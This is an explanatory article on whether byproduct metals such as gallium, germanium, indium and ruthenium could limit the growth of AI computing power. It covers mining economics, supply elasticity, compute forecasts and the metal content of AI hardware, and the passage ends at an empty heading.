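# Byproduct metals as a limit on the growth of AI computing power

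## What byproduct metals are and how compute forecasts are made

Producers recover a byproduct metal, or companion metal, mainly while mining or refining another metal, called its host. It would not be profitable to mine on its own. Several metals in the hardware that runs artificial intelligence (AI) are byproducts, including gallium, germanium and indium. Their output follows demand for their host metals and responds only weakly to their own prices. Forecasters who project how much computing power AI developers will have usually consider electricity, chip factories, data and money, but leave out byproduct metals.

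Whether that omission matters is an open question. One view is that a shortage of byproduct metals could slow the growth of AI. Another is that AI companies will always outbid other users because these metals are a tiny part of their expenses. A third is that the danger lies in a sudden cut-off, such as when a government stops exports. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of mining economics and of how forecasts of computing power are made.

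### Host and byproduct

Zinc ore typically holds a few grams of indium per tonne, too little to be worth mining for the indium alone. Nearly all the world's indium is a byproduct of zinc mining, and much smaller amounts are byproducts of tin and copper mining. These figures come from *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply* (Nassar, Graedel and Harper, 2015), a survey by three industrial ecologists at Yale University.

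The supply of indium therefore depends on how much zinc ore the world processes and on whether refiners extract the indium or discard it with the waste. The indium in the ore is worth too little to affect the mining company's decisions. Bellois and Ryan, in *Why understanding mineral associations is key to managing the critical minerals supply*, describe the same situation in South African platinum-group mining, where each company plans its output around the combined price of all the metals in its ore, regardless of the price of any one minor metal.

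A metal can be both a main product and a byproduct. Some silver deposits are rich enough to mine for silver, but about 71% of the world's silver comes from ores that companies mine mainly for zinc, lead, copper or gold.

### Companionality

Companionality measures this dependence as the percentage of a metal's primary production (production from mined ore rather than scrap) that comes as a byproduct. Nassar and colleagues estimated it for 62 metals and metalloids (elements such as selenium that share some properties of metals) in 2008. They classified each source by whether the metal was the main product there, which usually meant the one that earned the most revenue. For 38 of the 62, or 61%, more than half of world production came as a byproduct.

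Eighteen of the 38 are produced mainly in one or a few countries, and recyclers recover less than 1% of each from discarded products. Nassar and colleagues measured country concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of the producing countries, using shares from 2008. A single producer gives 10,000 and two equal producers give 5,000. All eighteen scored 5,000 or more. Most of them are rare earths, a family of chemically similar metals used in wind turbines, lighting and medical imaging, but germanium is also on the list. Gallium and indium are byproducts too but are not on the list, so they must have had a lower concentration score or a higher recycling rate.

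These numbers are uncertain because buyers and sellers of byproduct metals mostly deal by private contract and few mines report what they recover. Nassar and colleagues call their results "informed estimates". Companionality also changes over time. Molybdenum's moved between 75% and 47% from 1985 to 2013 as copper mines supplied less of it, while silver's fell only from 77% to 70% between 1998 and 2012. Researchers have still continued to use the 2008 set. *Alloy information helps prioritize material criticality lists*, a study with import data for 2020, takes its companionality figures from it, except for a few elements that the original survey did not cover.

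A count of main products has another defect. It puts a metal that earns 40% of a mine's revenue in the same class as one that earns a thousandth of it. Nassar and colleagues therefore proposed a finer measure, which turns on whether the metal could pay for the whole operation by itself. For one metal, with a sum over every operation *j* that sells it:

C = Σⱼ [ 100 × (1 − min(Rⱼ / Kⱼ, 1)) × Sⱼ ] / S

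Here Rⱼ is operation *j*'s revenue from the metal, and Kⱼ is the operation's total cost of sales, from mining through refining, including depreciation. Sⱼ is the amount of the metal the operation sells, and S is the total amount sold by all operations. The term min(Rⱼ / Kⱼ, 1) is the fraction of the costs that the metal covers, capped at 1. Subtracting this fraction from 1 gives the operation's dependence on other metals. The formula averages this dependence over all operations, weighted by the amount of the metal each sells.

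Suppose two mines supply all of a metal that sells for $1 million a tonne. The first sells 60 tonnes for $60 million and has total costs of $50 million. The metal covers all of its costs, so its dependence is 0. The second is mainly a zinc mine, with total costs of $400 million, and it sells 40 tonnes of the metal for $40 million. The metal covers a tenth of its costs, so its dependence is 90. Companionality is (0 × 60 + 90 × 40) / 100 = 36, compared with 40 by the simple count. If the price rose tenfold, the metal would cover all of the second mine's costs too, and companionality would fall to zero.

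Something close to that happened with rhodium. By the simple count it was 100% byproduct in 2008. When Nassar and colleagues applied the formula to 36 operations that produce platinum-group metals, rhodium's share was 48%, because its price that year was so high that it nearly paid for the mining. Ruthenium and iridium stayed at 95% and 99%. The correction can also raise a metal's share, as when a similar calculation for the rare earths moved yttrium from 29% to 84%, because its producers need revenue from the other rare earths to mine the ore profitably. The refinement would change little for most byproducts, because their revenue is a small fraction of the costs, and for many of them nobody has the mine-by-mine accounts it requires.

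### Price elasticity of supply

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in price. If a metal's price rises by 50% and producers then deliver 5% more of it, the elasticity is 5 / 50 = 0.1. Supply is inelastic when the elasticity is below 1.

Mines take years to open, so the supply of most minerals is fairly inelastic. Bellois and Ryan judge the supply of byproducts to be even less elastic, because a higher price for the byproduct does not justify mining more of the host metal. They estimate that byproduct prices are 50% more volatile than those of main metals. Nassar and colleagues agree that byproduct supply is relatively inelastic.

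An elasticity applies only to a particular span of time, though. Between 1975 and 2012, primary production of indium grew by 1,675% while that of zinc, its host metal, grew by 231%. Refiners got more than five times as much indium per tonne of zinc in 2012 as in 1975, mostly because they recovered more of what was already passing through their plants. Host production determines byproduct production over a few months, but this was not true of indium over these decades. The periods that matter for a forecast of AI are longer than a few months and shorter than several decades.

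### How a compute forecast works

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Forecasters count the work in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a sum or product of two numbers. They often count hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the computing power of a mixed stock of chips. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

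Forecasters typically start from a trend and then check whether the world can supply each input the trend requires. For each input, they estimate the largest training run its supply would allow. The input that allows the smallest run sets the overall limit and is called the binding constraint.

A 2024 report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, is a good example of how these forecasts are made, although its figures are now out of date. At the time, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of that growth would lead to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI then estimated the limits that power, chip manufacturing, data and latency would place on training runs.

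The power estimate shows how such a ceiling is calculated. Epoch AI assumed that US data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from roughly 40 gigawatts to about 90 in 2030. Ordinary data centres would need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. The best-placed company might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, to one training run. Meta had trained its model Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected each megawatt to deliver 24 times as much computation per run by 2030, with a factor of four from more efficient chips, two from arithmetic with fewer digits and three from longer runs. Eight gigawatts is about 300 times Meta's 27 megawatts, and 300 × 24 × 4 × 10²⁵ comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI published a wide range instead of a single figure, since every step is uncertain.

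| Constraint | What sets the ceiling | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP, 80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | Text, images and video to train on | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

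For chips, Epoch AI looked at the packaging that joins a processor to its memory and at the fast stacked memory itself, which were then limiting production. It projected that production would grow 30% to 100% a year, enough for about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030. It based the data limit on an estimated 500 trillion words of text on the indexed web, plus images and video. Latency is a limit because chips have to exchange results at every layer of a model. Each training step therefore takes a minimum time, which limits the number of steps in a run that must finish within months.

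Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be technically feasible by 2030, so the trend could continue until then. Power would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Epoch AI estimated that the necessary chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would pay for them. Money has since become a significant limit. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and argued that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

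### Where materials are missing

Raw materials are not among the four constraints, and no metal appears as an input in the appendices or notes. Epoch AI mentions aluminium smelters only to compare electricity use, since the largest draw around a gigawatt. It did count other physical delays, of up to two years for the delivery of a transformer and about ten years for a transmission line.

The part of the calculation most closely related to byproduct metals would be the optical links between data centres, which let one training run use several sites. Epoch AI estimated that these links could carry 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030. It considered the expansion fairly simple engineering, mostly laying more fibre, and the cost modest compared with that of the chips. It did not estimate the supply of lasers for the links. Manufacturers build many of these lasers on indium phosphide, a compound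 of indium and phosphorus.

When a forecast takes the lowest of several ceilings, leaving out an input amounts to assuming that its supply is unlimited. That is a sensible shortcut for most of the thousands of things in a data centre, and in 2024 it may have looked sensible for indium too. The shortcut has persisted. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the trends to training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, and gives chips and energy as examples of supply bottlenecks. When Epoch AI examined the AI chip supply chain again in 2026, it tracked processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. A Stanford course page covers chips, memory, energy and the links between chips, but nothing further upstream.

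### How fast compute is growing in 2026

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew by a factor of about six.

Single sites are growing faster. By Epoch AI's June 2026 count, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to about 760,000 in May 2026. The trend rests on only ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data at random within their likely errors, yearly growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027.

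Neither rate translates directly into demand for metal, because each generation of chips does more work per chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the number of Google's own AI chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 over the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled.

Even with that discount, mining grows much more slowly. Zinc production grew by about 3% a year between 1975 and 2012, and indium, in a period of exceptional growth, by about 8%. An industry that expands by 150% a year can rely on such slow-growing suppliers for a long time if it uses very little of what they produce, so the next question is which of these metals AI hardware contains and how much of the world's output it uses.

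## Which materials in AI hardware are byproducts

The processors that train and run AI models are mostly copper by weight. They contain byproduct metals only as very thin films and trace ingredients. Larger amounts of these metals go into the equipment around the processors, such as optical links, power converters, fans and disk drives.

*Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) is the standard reference on world production of each metal. It is a yearly volume in which specialists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) cover each mineral in about two pages. There is much less information on the metals inside AI hardware, only general engineering knowledge, a few measurements and some rough estimates.

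### Logic and memory chips

A logic chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), has billions of transistors in the surface of a piece of silicon, with layers of metal wiring above them. The silicon comes from quartz and is not a byproduct.

Hafnium is part of nearly every transistor in an advanced chip. A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate acts through a thin insulating layer to turn the current underneath on or off. Chipmakers originally used silicon dioxide as the insulator, but as transistors shrank, the layer became so thin that current leaked through it. In 2007 they began replacing it with hafnium oxide, which has the same electrical effect at several times the thickness. Makers of memory chips use similar oxides in the capacitors that store data.

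Transistors use very little hafnium. A layer of hafnium oxide two nanometres thick over a whole 300-millimetre wafer contains about 1.2 milligrams of the metal. If the folded surfaces of modern transistors multiply the area by ten and manufacturing wastes nine-tenths of the hafnium, a million wafers would need about 120 kilograms. Johnston (2026) estimates in *Zirconium and Hafnium* that the United States alone imported 72 tonnes of unwrought hafnium in 2025. The metal's leading use is in superalloys, which keep their strength at high temperatures.

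Hafnium and its host metal, zirconium, both come from the mineral zircon, which typically contains about 50 parts of zirconium to one of hafnium, according to Johnston (2025) in the previous edition. Ceramics makers, the main users of zircon, don't need to separate the two metals. Nuclear reactors need zirconium without hafnium, because hafnium absorbs neutrons, and refiners who supply this zirconium get hafnium metal as a byproduct (USGS, *Zirconium and Hafnium*, 2024). Hafnium supply therefore depends more on demand for reactor-grade zirconium than on total zircon mining.

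Chipmakers use germanium in logic chips in two ways. They mix it into the silicon on either side of some transistors, where it squeezes the crystal and lets charge move faster. In the newest transistor design, they also grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch the silicon-germanium away, which means much of that germanium never reaches the finished chip.

Copper makes up most of a chip's wiring. Tungsten fills many of the vertical contacts, and a film of tantalum or a tantalum compound keeps the copper from spreading into the surrounding insulation. Some chipmakers add a thin cobalt lining to help the copper fill narrow trenches. Ruthenium is beginning to emerge as an alternative to these metals because copper conducts poorly in extremely narrow wires. The International Platinum Group Metals Association's *PGM Fact Sheet Ruthenium* (2026) describes nanometre-scale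 ruthenium films in the wiring of very small devices and forecasts that their use will grow.

AI hardware uses gallium in lasers and power supplies. GPUs are silicon chips, so a gallium shortage would affect them only indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025), by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, mistakenly describes AI training as requiring thousands of GPUs "containing gallium arsenide semiconductors". Gallium arsenide is a different semiconductor, which manufacturers use mainly for radio chips, lasers and other light-emitting devices.

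### Packages and circuit boards

Packaging joins a processor to its stacks of memory and connects both to a circuit board. The connections are mostly copper and solder, and the solder is mostly tin with a little silver, which is largely a byproduct. Some solders contain indium, which melts at a low temperature and stays soft.

The board also carries hundreds of small components. Capacitors store charge to steady the voltage, and they contain tantalum or a barium-based ceramic. A few ceramic capacitors also contain palladium. According to the platinum group association, the resistors on almost every circuit board use ruthenium oxide as their resistive material.

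The best evidence on what an accelerator contains is Falk and colleagues' composition analysis of the A100, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2020. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, uses this analysis to assign a share of the metal in its GPUs to ten training runs, in proportion to how much of the GPUs' three-year working life the runs used. That share came to 307 grams of copper, 10 of iron, 4.5 of tin, 3.0 of silicon and 2.5 of nickel. Aluminium, calcium, chromium and barium followed in smaller amounts, and every other element came to less than about a milligram. Most of the copper is in the heat sink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the processor.

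Gallium, germanium, indium, hafnium, ruthenium and cobalt are each present at less than a milligram, so each weighs less than about 1/300,000 as much as the copper. If one card contained a kilogram of copper, a million cards would hold at most about three kilograms of each of these six metals. That figure excludes metal wasted in manufacturing, as well as the network, power and storage equipment. Newer accelerators may also have a different composition.

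*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It estimates the metal depletion caused by making 174 Nvidia workstation cards, weighting each metal by its rarity relative to antimony. It attributes 6.05 × 10⁻³ kilograms of antimony equivalent to the casing, heat sink, circuit board and other fixed parts of a card. Each square centimetre of processor adds only 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ kilograms, and each square centimetre of memory 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. By these estimates, about 99.9% of the depletion for a card with an eight-square-centimetre processor and 80 gigabytes of memory comes from parts other than the chips.

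Those inputs are rough. The processor figure comes from Intel chips made in 2016 and 2017 with much coarser circuits, and the value for the rest of the card comes from the A100 alone. Morand and colleagues found that metal depletion per card hardly changed over the period, but they used one fixed value for most of the card, which makes that result almost inevitable. A rarity index also does not measure how easily producers can increase output, which is the main concern with byproducts.

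### Optical links

Electrical signals fade quickly in copper wires at high data rates, so data centres use optical fibre for longer connections. A transceiver at each end turns electrical signals into light and back. It contains a laser, a light detector and control chips.

Many of the lasers and high-speed detectors in the transceivers are made of indium phosphide. Manufacturers also make lasers for short links from gallium arsenide. Crangle (2026), in *Indium*, expects AI to raise demand for indium phosphide, but most of the world's indium still goes into indium tin oxide, a transparent conductive coating for flat screens. Refiners usually recover indium from sphalerite, the main zinc ore.

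Manufacturers add a little germanium dioxide to the glass core of optical fibre, which makes the core bend light more strongly and keeps the light from escaping. Some detectors also contain germanium, and silicon-germanium chips amplify the signals. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) ranks fibre optics as the largest US use, ahead of infrared optics, but that category covers all telecommunications, and the data centre share is unknown.

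Germanium is harder to classify than indium. Producers extract it from zinc-refining residues and the ash of certain coals. In a yearbook chapter on 2023, also called *Germanium*, Tolcin (2026) reports that Yunnan Lincang Xinyuan, a Chinese company, mined the metal from a lignite deposit and made 47.7 tonnes of germanium products that year. World output was between 100 and 200 tonnes. If the company digs that coal mainly for its germanium, and if its products contained little recycled or purchased metal, about a quarter to a half of the world's germanium was not a byproduct. Tolcin also notes that changes in zinc and coal production are generally a poor guide to germanium supply, because only a few mines and plants recover it.

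Even in the range of 100 to 200 tonnes, the lower end may be too low. Yunnan Chihong, another Chinese company, reported 65.9 tonnes for the same year. The two companies' figures add up to about 114 tonnes, although some of the metal may be counted in both. That total excludes Belgium, Canada, Russia and all other Chinese producers.

### Power, cooling and storage

Electricity reaches a data centre at high voltage, and equipment converts it in several steps to the roughly one volt that a processor needs. Each step loses some energy as heat. Gallium nitride transistors switch faster and lose less energy than silicon ones, and data centres increasingly use them, according to a podcast by Argus, a commodity price reporting company. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) attributes 73% of US gallium consumption to integrated circuits and 26% to devices that emit or detect light. Neither figure is broken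 down to show data centres' share.

Nobody mines gallium for itself on a commercial scale. Producers recover most of it while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. A smaller amount comes from zinc residues.

Cobalt is used in chips and in some of the lithium-ion batteries that provide backup power. Batteries are its leading use worldwide, mostly for vehicles and portable devices. *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, attributes 78% of supply to copper mining, 22% to nickel mining and only 1% to mines whose main product is cobalt (rounding brings the total to 101%). Cobalt is therefore clearly a byproduct by the simple count. It would be less of one by the revenue formula of Nassar and colleagues, because it can contribute substantially to a copper mine's income when its price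 is high.

Data centres use rare earths mainly in the permanent magnets of fans and hard disk drives. These magnets are mostly iron and neodymium, a light rare earth. Manufacturers add the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium to magnets that must work at high temperatures. Ceramic capacitors also contain small quantities of dysprosium and other heavy rare earths.

Rare earths can be a primary product or a byproduct, depending on the deposit. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, describes the ore at Mountain Pass, California, as a primary product, while producers in the southeastern United States get the rare-earth mineral monazite from heavy-mineral sands that also yield zircon and titanium minerals. At Bayan Obo in northern China, the world's largest rare-earth mine, miners also extract iron from the same deposit. The supply of heavy rare earths also depends on the lighter ones, which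 are mined with them in larger amounts. Yttrium, whose companionality rose sharply under the revenue formula, is a heavy rare earth.

Hard disks store much of the data that AI companies collect, and they are a major use of ruthenium. A thin ruthenium layer beneath the magnetic coating, which is usually an alloy of cobalt and platinum, aligns the coating's grains so that each bit takes up less space. Solid-state drives store data in memory chips and have no magnetic coating or magnets.

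Ruthenium is a byproduct of platinum and palladium mining. It makes up a larger share of the platinum group metals in South Africa's UG2 ore layer than in the Merensky Reef, the other main source, so its potential supply has risen as companies have mined more UG2. The consultancy Metals Focus expects ruthenium to remain in short supply in 2026 as AI-related demand for disk drives offsets weaker demand from chemical makers, according to Kitco's *Platinum shines brightest in bullish 2026 PGM outlook* (2026). The platinum group association's figures do not yet show much of an AI effect, because the 7-tonne rise in world ruthenium demand between 2019 and 2025 came mainly from the chemical industry, while electrical demand was roughly flat. The newest disk drives, which heat the disk surface while writing to it, need much less ruthenium.

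### Metals mined mainly for themselves

Copper, tin, tungsten and tantalum are just as important to AI hardware, but mining companies can open mines for them when prices rise. Copper is the easiest to classify because most of it comes from mines that exist to produce it, though some comes from nickel, zinc and gold mines. Most tin and tungsten also come from deposits that companies mine for those metals, although the two sometimes occur together.

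Small-scale miners in central Africa dig for tantalum ore directly, often in areas that also yield tin and tungsten, while companies in Australia and Brazil recover tantalum alongside lithium or tin. According to USGS figures for 2025, Congo (Kinshasa), Rwanda and Nigeria produced about 2,090 of the world's 2,500 tonnes, and Australia and Brazil produced only 240. Tantalum is therefore mostly a main product or co-product, meaning one of several metals that together pay for the mine. Its supply can still be unreliable. Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026) links a sharp price rise to landslides at a major Congolese mine.

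### How much data centres need

The most widely quoted estimate of mineral demand from data centres comes from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), which puts their gallium demand in 2030 at up to 10% of current supply. A chart in the same report, as relayed by The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, gives 11% for gallium, 3% for rare earths and 2% each for copper (512,000 tonnes) and silicon (75,000 tonnes).

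These percentages compare the minerals needed for the growth in data centre capacity in 2030 with world demand for each mineral in 2024. They cover all data centres, so AI accounts for only part of them. They are not shares of demand in 2030, when other uses will probably have grown too. The percentages depend on the IEA's 2025 projection of data centre growth, and faster growth would raise them.

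The gallium figure is probably a high estimate. If total demand in 2024 was close to the 848 tonnes of primary output that Schnebele reports, 11% would be about 93 tonnes. A gallium nitride layer five micrometres thick on a 200-millimetre silicon wafer holds about 0.8 grams of gallium. Even if manufacturers wasted nine-tenths of the metal, 93 tonnes would supply nearly 12 million wafers a year, which seems far more than data centres could use for power conversion. A solid gallium arsenide wafer 150 millimetres wide contains about 30 grams, but 93 tonnes would still be enough for about three million of them if none were wasted.

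Other forecasts are less well supported. FP Analytics attributes to AI a 37% rise in germanium demand and an 85% rise in gallium demand by 2033. It takes these figures from commercial market reports and does not explain how AI's contribution was separated from that of other buyers.

The table combines these estimates with the latest production figures. Output figures are for 2025 unless the table gives another year, and the figures for copper, tin and tungsten are rounded.

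| Metal | Host | Companionality | World output (tonnes) | Leading producer | Data centre share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Aluminium, some zinc | About 100% | 900 | China, 99% | Up to 11% in 2030 (IEA) |
| Germanium | Zinc, lignite | Uncertain, perhaps well below 100% | 100–200 (2023) | China | Unknown |
| Indium | Zinc | Nearly 100% | 1,100 | China, 70% | Unknown, but screens use most |
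| Hafnium | Zirconium | About 100% | No estimate | No estimate | Unknown, probably tiny |
| Ruthenium | Platinum, palladium | 95% (2008) | About 30 | South Africa, over 90% | Unknown |
| Cobalt | Copper, nickel | About 99% | 310,000 | Congo (Kinshasa), 73% | Unknown, probably small |
| Heavy rare earths | Light rare earths, iron | 84% for yttrium (2008) | 390,000 for all rare earths, as oxides (2024) | China | 3% for all rare earths in 2030 (IEA) |
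| Tantalum | Sometimes lithium or tin | Low | 2,500 | Congo (Kinshasa), 52% | Unknown |
| Copper | Mostly none | Low | About 23 million | Chile | 2% in 2030 (IEA) |
| Tin | Mostly none | Low | About 300,000 | China | Unknown |
| Tungsten | Mostly none | Low | About 80,000 | China | Unknown |

Some production figures are also disputed or incomplete. Ewing (2026) estimates in *Cobalt* that mines produced 310,000 tonnes in 2025, while the Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market Report H1 2026* (2026) puts mine supply at 267,000. The USGS publishes no world total for hafnium. Crangle derived much of the indium estimate from trade data, plant capacity and changes in zinc and lead smelting, because few countries report indium output.

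The rare-earth total comes from USGS's *Rare Earths* (2025) and includes large amounts of light rare earths. For 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* lists 270,000 tonnes of oxides for China and 51,000 for the United States.

Because these markets differ in size, a purchase that is trivial in one can be large in another. Ten tonnes of additional demand would equal a third of annual mine production of ruthenium and 5% to 10% of annual germanium output, but only about 1% of annual output for gallium or indium and about 0.003% for cobalt.

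## The case that byproduct metals can limit compute growth

A small metal market can grow quickly if miners open new mines when the price rises. People who see byproduct metals as a limit argue that producers of these metals cannot respond this way. They also argue that the AI industry is growing so fast that a use too small to notice today could take much of the world's output of a metal within a few years.

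Most people who make the argument about supply were writing about industries other than AI computing. Industrial ecologists, who trace how materials move through the economy, make it about electronics, solar power and alloys. *Alloy information* warns that supplies of the minor metals in alloys can be slow to follow rapid changes in demand, and that critical metals have no satisfactory substitute in many of their uses. Nassar and colleagues point out that where a substitute exists, it is often another byproduct, frequently of the same host metal.

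### Barnard's argument

Michael Barnard, an energy strategist, supports this view even though he usually argues against fears of metal shortages. In CleanTechnica's *How Minor Metals Could Cause Major Electrification Bottlenecks*, he writes that forecasts of lithium and cobalt shortages rely on extreme assumptions and ignore how markets adjust. He worries more about byproduct metals because a surge in demand for indium does not lead anyone to mine indium.

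Barnard also thinks the supply of some byproducts could shrink. Refiners extract tellurium from newly mined copper, but recycled copper yields none, so more copper recycling means less tellurium. Nassar and colleagues describe a similar risk for antimony and bismuth, which come mainly from lead ores, because miners may dig less lead if car makers move away from lead batteries.

One weak point in Barnard's argument is his treatment of cobalt. He assumes its producers can respond to demand fairly independently, although about 99% of cobalt is a byproduct. Either he is wrong about cobalt or byproduct status matters less than he suggests. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (2026) gives some support to the first possibility. It found that the cobalt market's response to transition-related demand was flat and uncertain, unlike the responses of copper and nickel, and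 offers cobalt's byproduct status as one possible explanation.

The other weak point is his claim that refiners leave indium in the waste if its price dips even slightly. If so, a slight rise should bring the indium back, making supply quite responsive to price until refiners are recovering all they can. Kurt Cobb, a freelance energy writer, also leaves out recovery. In Resilience's *Some key metals are byproducts of mining other metals; that’s a problem* (2025), he writes that gallium supply depends almost exclusively on how much aluminium and zinc ore companies extract, however high the price goes. A stronger version of the argument has to include the recovery rate.

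### How price affects output

The yearly output of a byproduct, Q, depends on three quantities:

Q = H × c × r

H is the amount of host ore that producers process in a year, c is the amount of byproduct in each tonne of ore, and r is the recovery rate, the share of the byproduct that they extract. If they process 10 million tonnes of ore with 10 grams of indium per tonne, the ore contains 100 tonnes of indium. At a recovery rate of 40%, they recover 40 tonnes.

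*Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts on the future contribution*, a study of solar technologies, reports that the world produced 51.3 grams of indium and 7.0 grams of germanium for each tonne of zinc in 2016. If the extra ore had been similar, another million tonnes of zinc would have yielded about 51 tonnes of indium and 7 tonnes of germanium. Unlike indium output, germanium output per tonne of zinc had fallen over time, even though the ore contained more germanium than refiners were extracting.

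A higher price first raises the recovery rate. A refinery far from the mine often decides whether to recover the byproduct. For example, germanium from Red Dog, a zinc mine in Alaska, is recovered at Teck Resources' plant in British Columbia, according to S&P Global (2026). Separating the byproduct requires equipment, chemicals and labour, so it is worthwhile only if the metal sells for more than they cost. Plants whose residues are rich in the metal start recovering it at a low price, and others join as the price rises.

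Recovery rates can be as low as 10%, so this stage may add a lot of metal. It ends when refiners recover as much as known technology allows at that price. Output then equals the supply potential, the amount that producers could extract each year from the host ore they already process.

From then on, output can grow much further only if mines dig more ore, which depends on their income from all the metals in it. Ryter, Bhuwalka and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves*, express a mine's cash flow in a given year as:

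cash flow = Σ (production of each metal × its price) − ore treated × cost per tonne of ore

In their model, a mine operates when its cash flow is positive. Suppose a zinc mine earns $99 million a year from zinc and $1 million from indium. If the price of indium triples, the mine's total revenue rises by 2%, to $102 million. If zinc mines have a supply elasticity of 0.5, meaning they dig 0.5% more ore when revenue per tonne rises by 1%, then tripling the price of indium increases both ore and indium output by 1%.

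When producers already recover all of the byproduct, its elasticity of supply is therefore its share of mine revenue multiplied by the host metal's elasticity of supply. Here that is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

Even this overstates the response, because the extra ore also contains zinc. Buyers will take more zinc only at a lower price, which discourages mining. Ryter and colleagues used a demand elasticity of −0.05 for copper, so the price must fall by nearly a fifth before buyers take 1% more. If demand for zinc were equally unresponsive, the zinc price would fall by about 1.8%. That would cancel most of the 2% gain in revenue, and ore output would rise by only about 0.09%.

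### The supply curve

The supply curve begins at the price that covers the cheapest plant's recovery costs and slopes up as more refiners recover the metal. If the highest possible recovery rate in the example is 80%, output can double from 40 to 80 tonnes a year. The curve then becomes almost vertical, and tripling the price adds less than a tonne.

At extremely high prices, the supply curve bends to the right again. If indium cost a hundred times its original price, the example mine would earn $100 million from it, slightly more than from zinc. Companies would then plan mines around indium, as they nearly could with rhodium when its price was high in 2008. *The role of co-products in stabilizing the metal mining industry* (Campbell, 1985) also works out a theoretical short-run supply curve that includes byproduct, co-product and main-product behaviour.

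The case for a limit is that AI demand will push some metals onto the nearly vertical part of their supply curves and keep them there for years.

### How quickly a small use grows

Suppose AI hardware takes 1% of a metal's supply and its use of the metal grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing. AI would need 2.5% of today's supply after one year, 16% after three years and 98% after five. The general formula for the number of years until AI needs the whole of today's supply is:

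t = ln(1 / s) / ln(g)

Here s is AI's initial share and g is the factor by which its use of the metal grows each year.

The five-year figure is too short for most metals, because the amount used depends on the number of chips and the power they draw, not on the FLOP they perform. A new chip that does twice the work with the same power doesn't need a bigger heat sink, fan or power converter. Lasers are harder to judge, since faster chips usually exchange more data, which can require more lasers.

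Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, power use grows by 2.5 / 1.4, or about 1.79-fold. If AI's use of a metal grows at the same rate, it goes from 1% to 100% of today's supply in about eight years. For a broader set of chips, Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement at 26%, which shortens the time to slightly less than seven years.

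Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that, each year from 2019 to 2025, the leading AI systems' power needs doubled and their number of chips grew 1.6-fold. The table applies these rates to three starting shares.

| What the metal follows | Growth per year | Years from 0.1% to 100% | Years from 1% to 100% | Years from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
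| Power, measured in leading systems | 2.0-fold | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Power, from the 40% efficiency gain | 1.79-fold | 11.9 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Number of chips in leading systems | 1.6-fold | 14.7 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Extra supply does not delay these dates by much. At 1.79-fold annual growth, doubling a metal's output delays them by 1.2 years. Refiners took 37 years to increase the indium they got per tonne of zinc more than fivefold. If they did it again, AI demand would absorb the increase in about three years.

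Other users would face a shortage much earlier. If supply grows by 3% a year, as zinc production did between 1975 and 2012, and AI's use grows by 79% a year, AI's added demand exceeds the added supply once AI uses more than about 4% of the metal. Starting from 1%, AI would reach that share in slightly more than two years. After that, refiners have to raise recovery rates every year or other users have to make do with less.

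### Assumptions an opponent would attack

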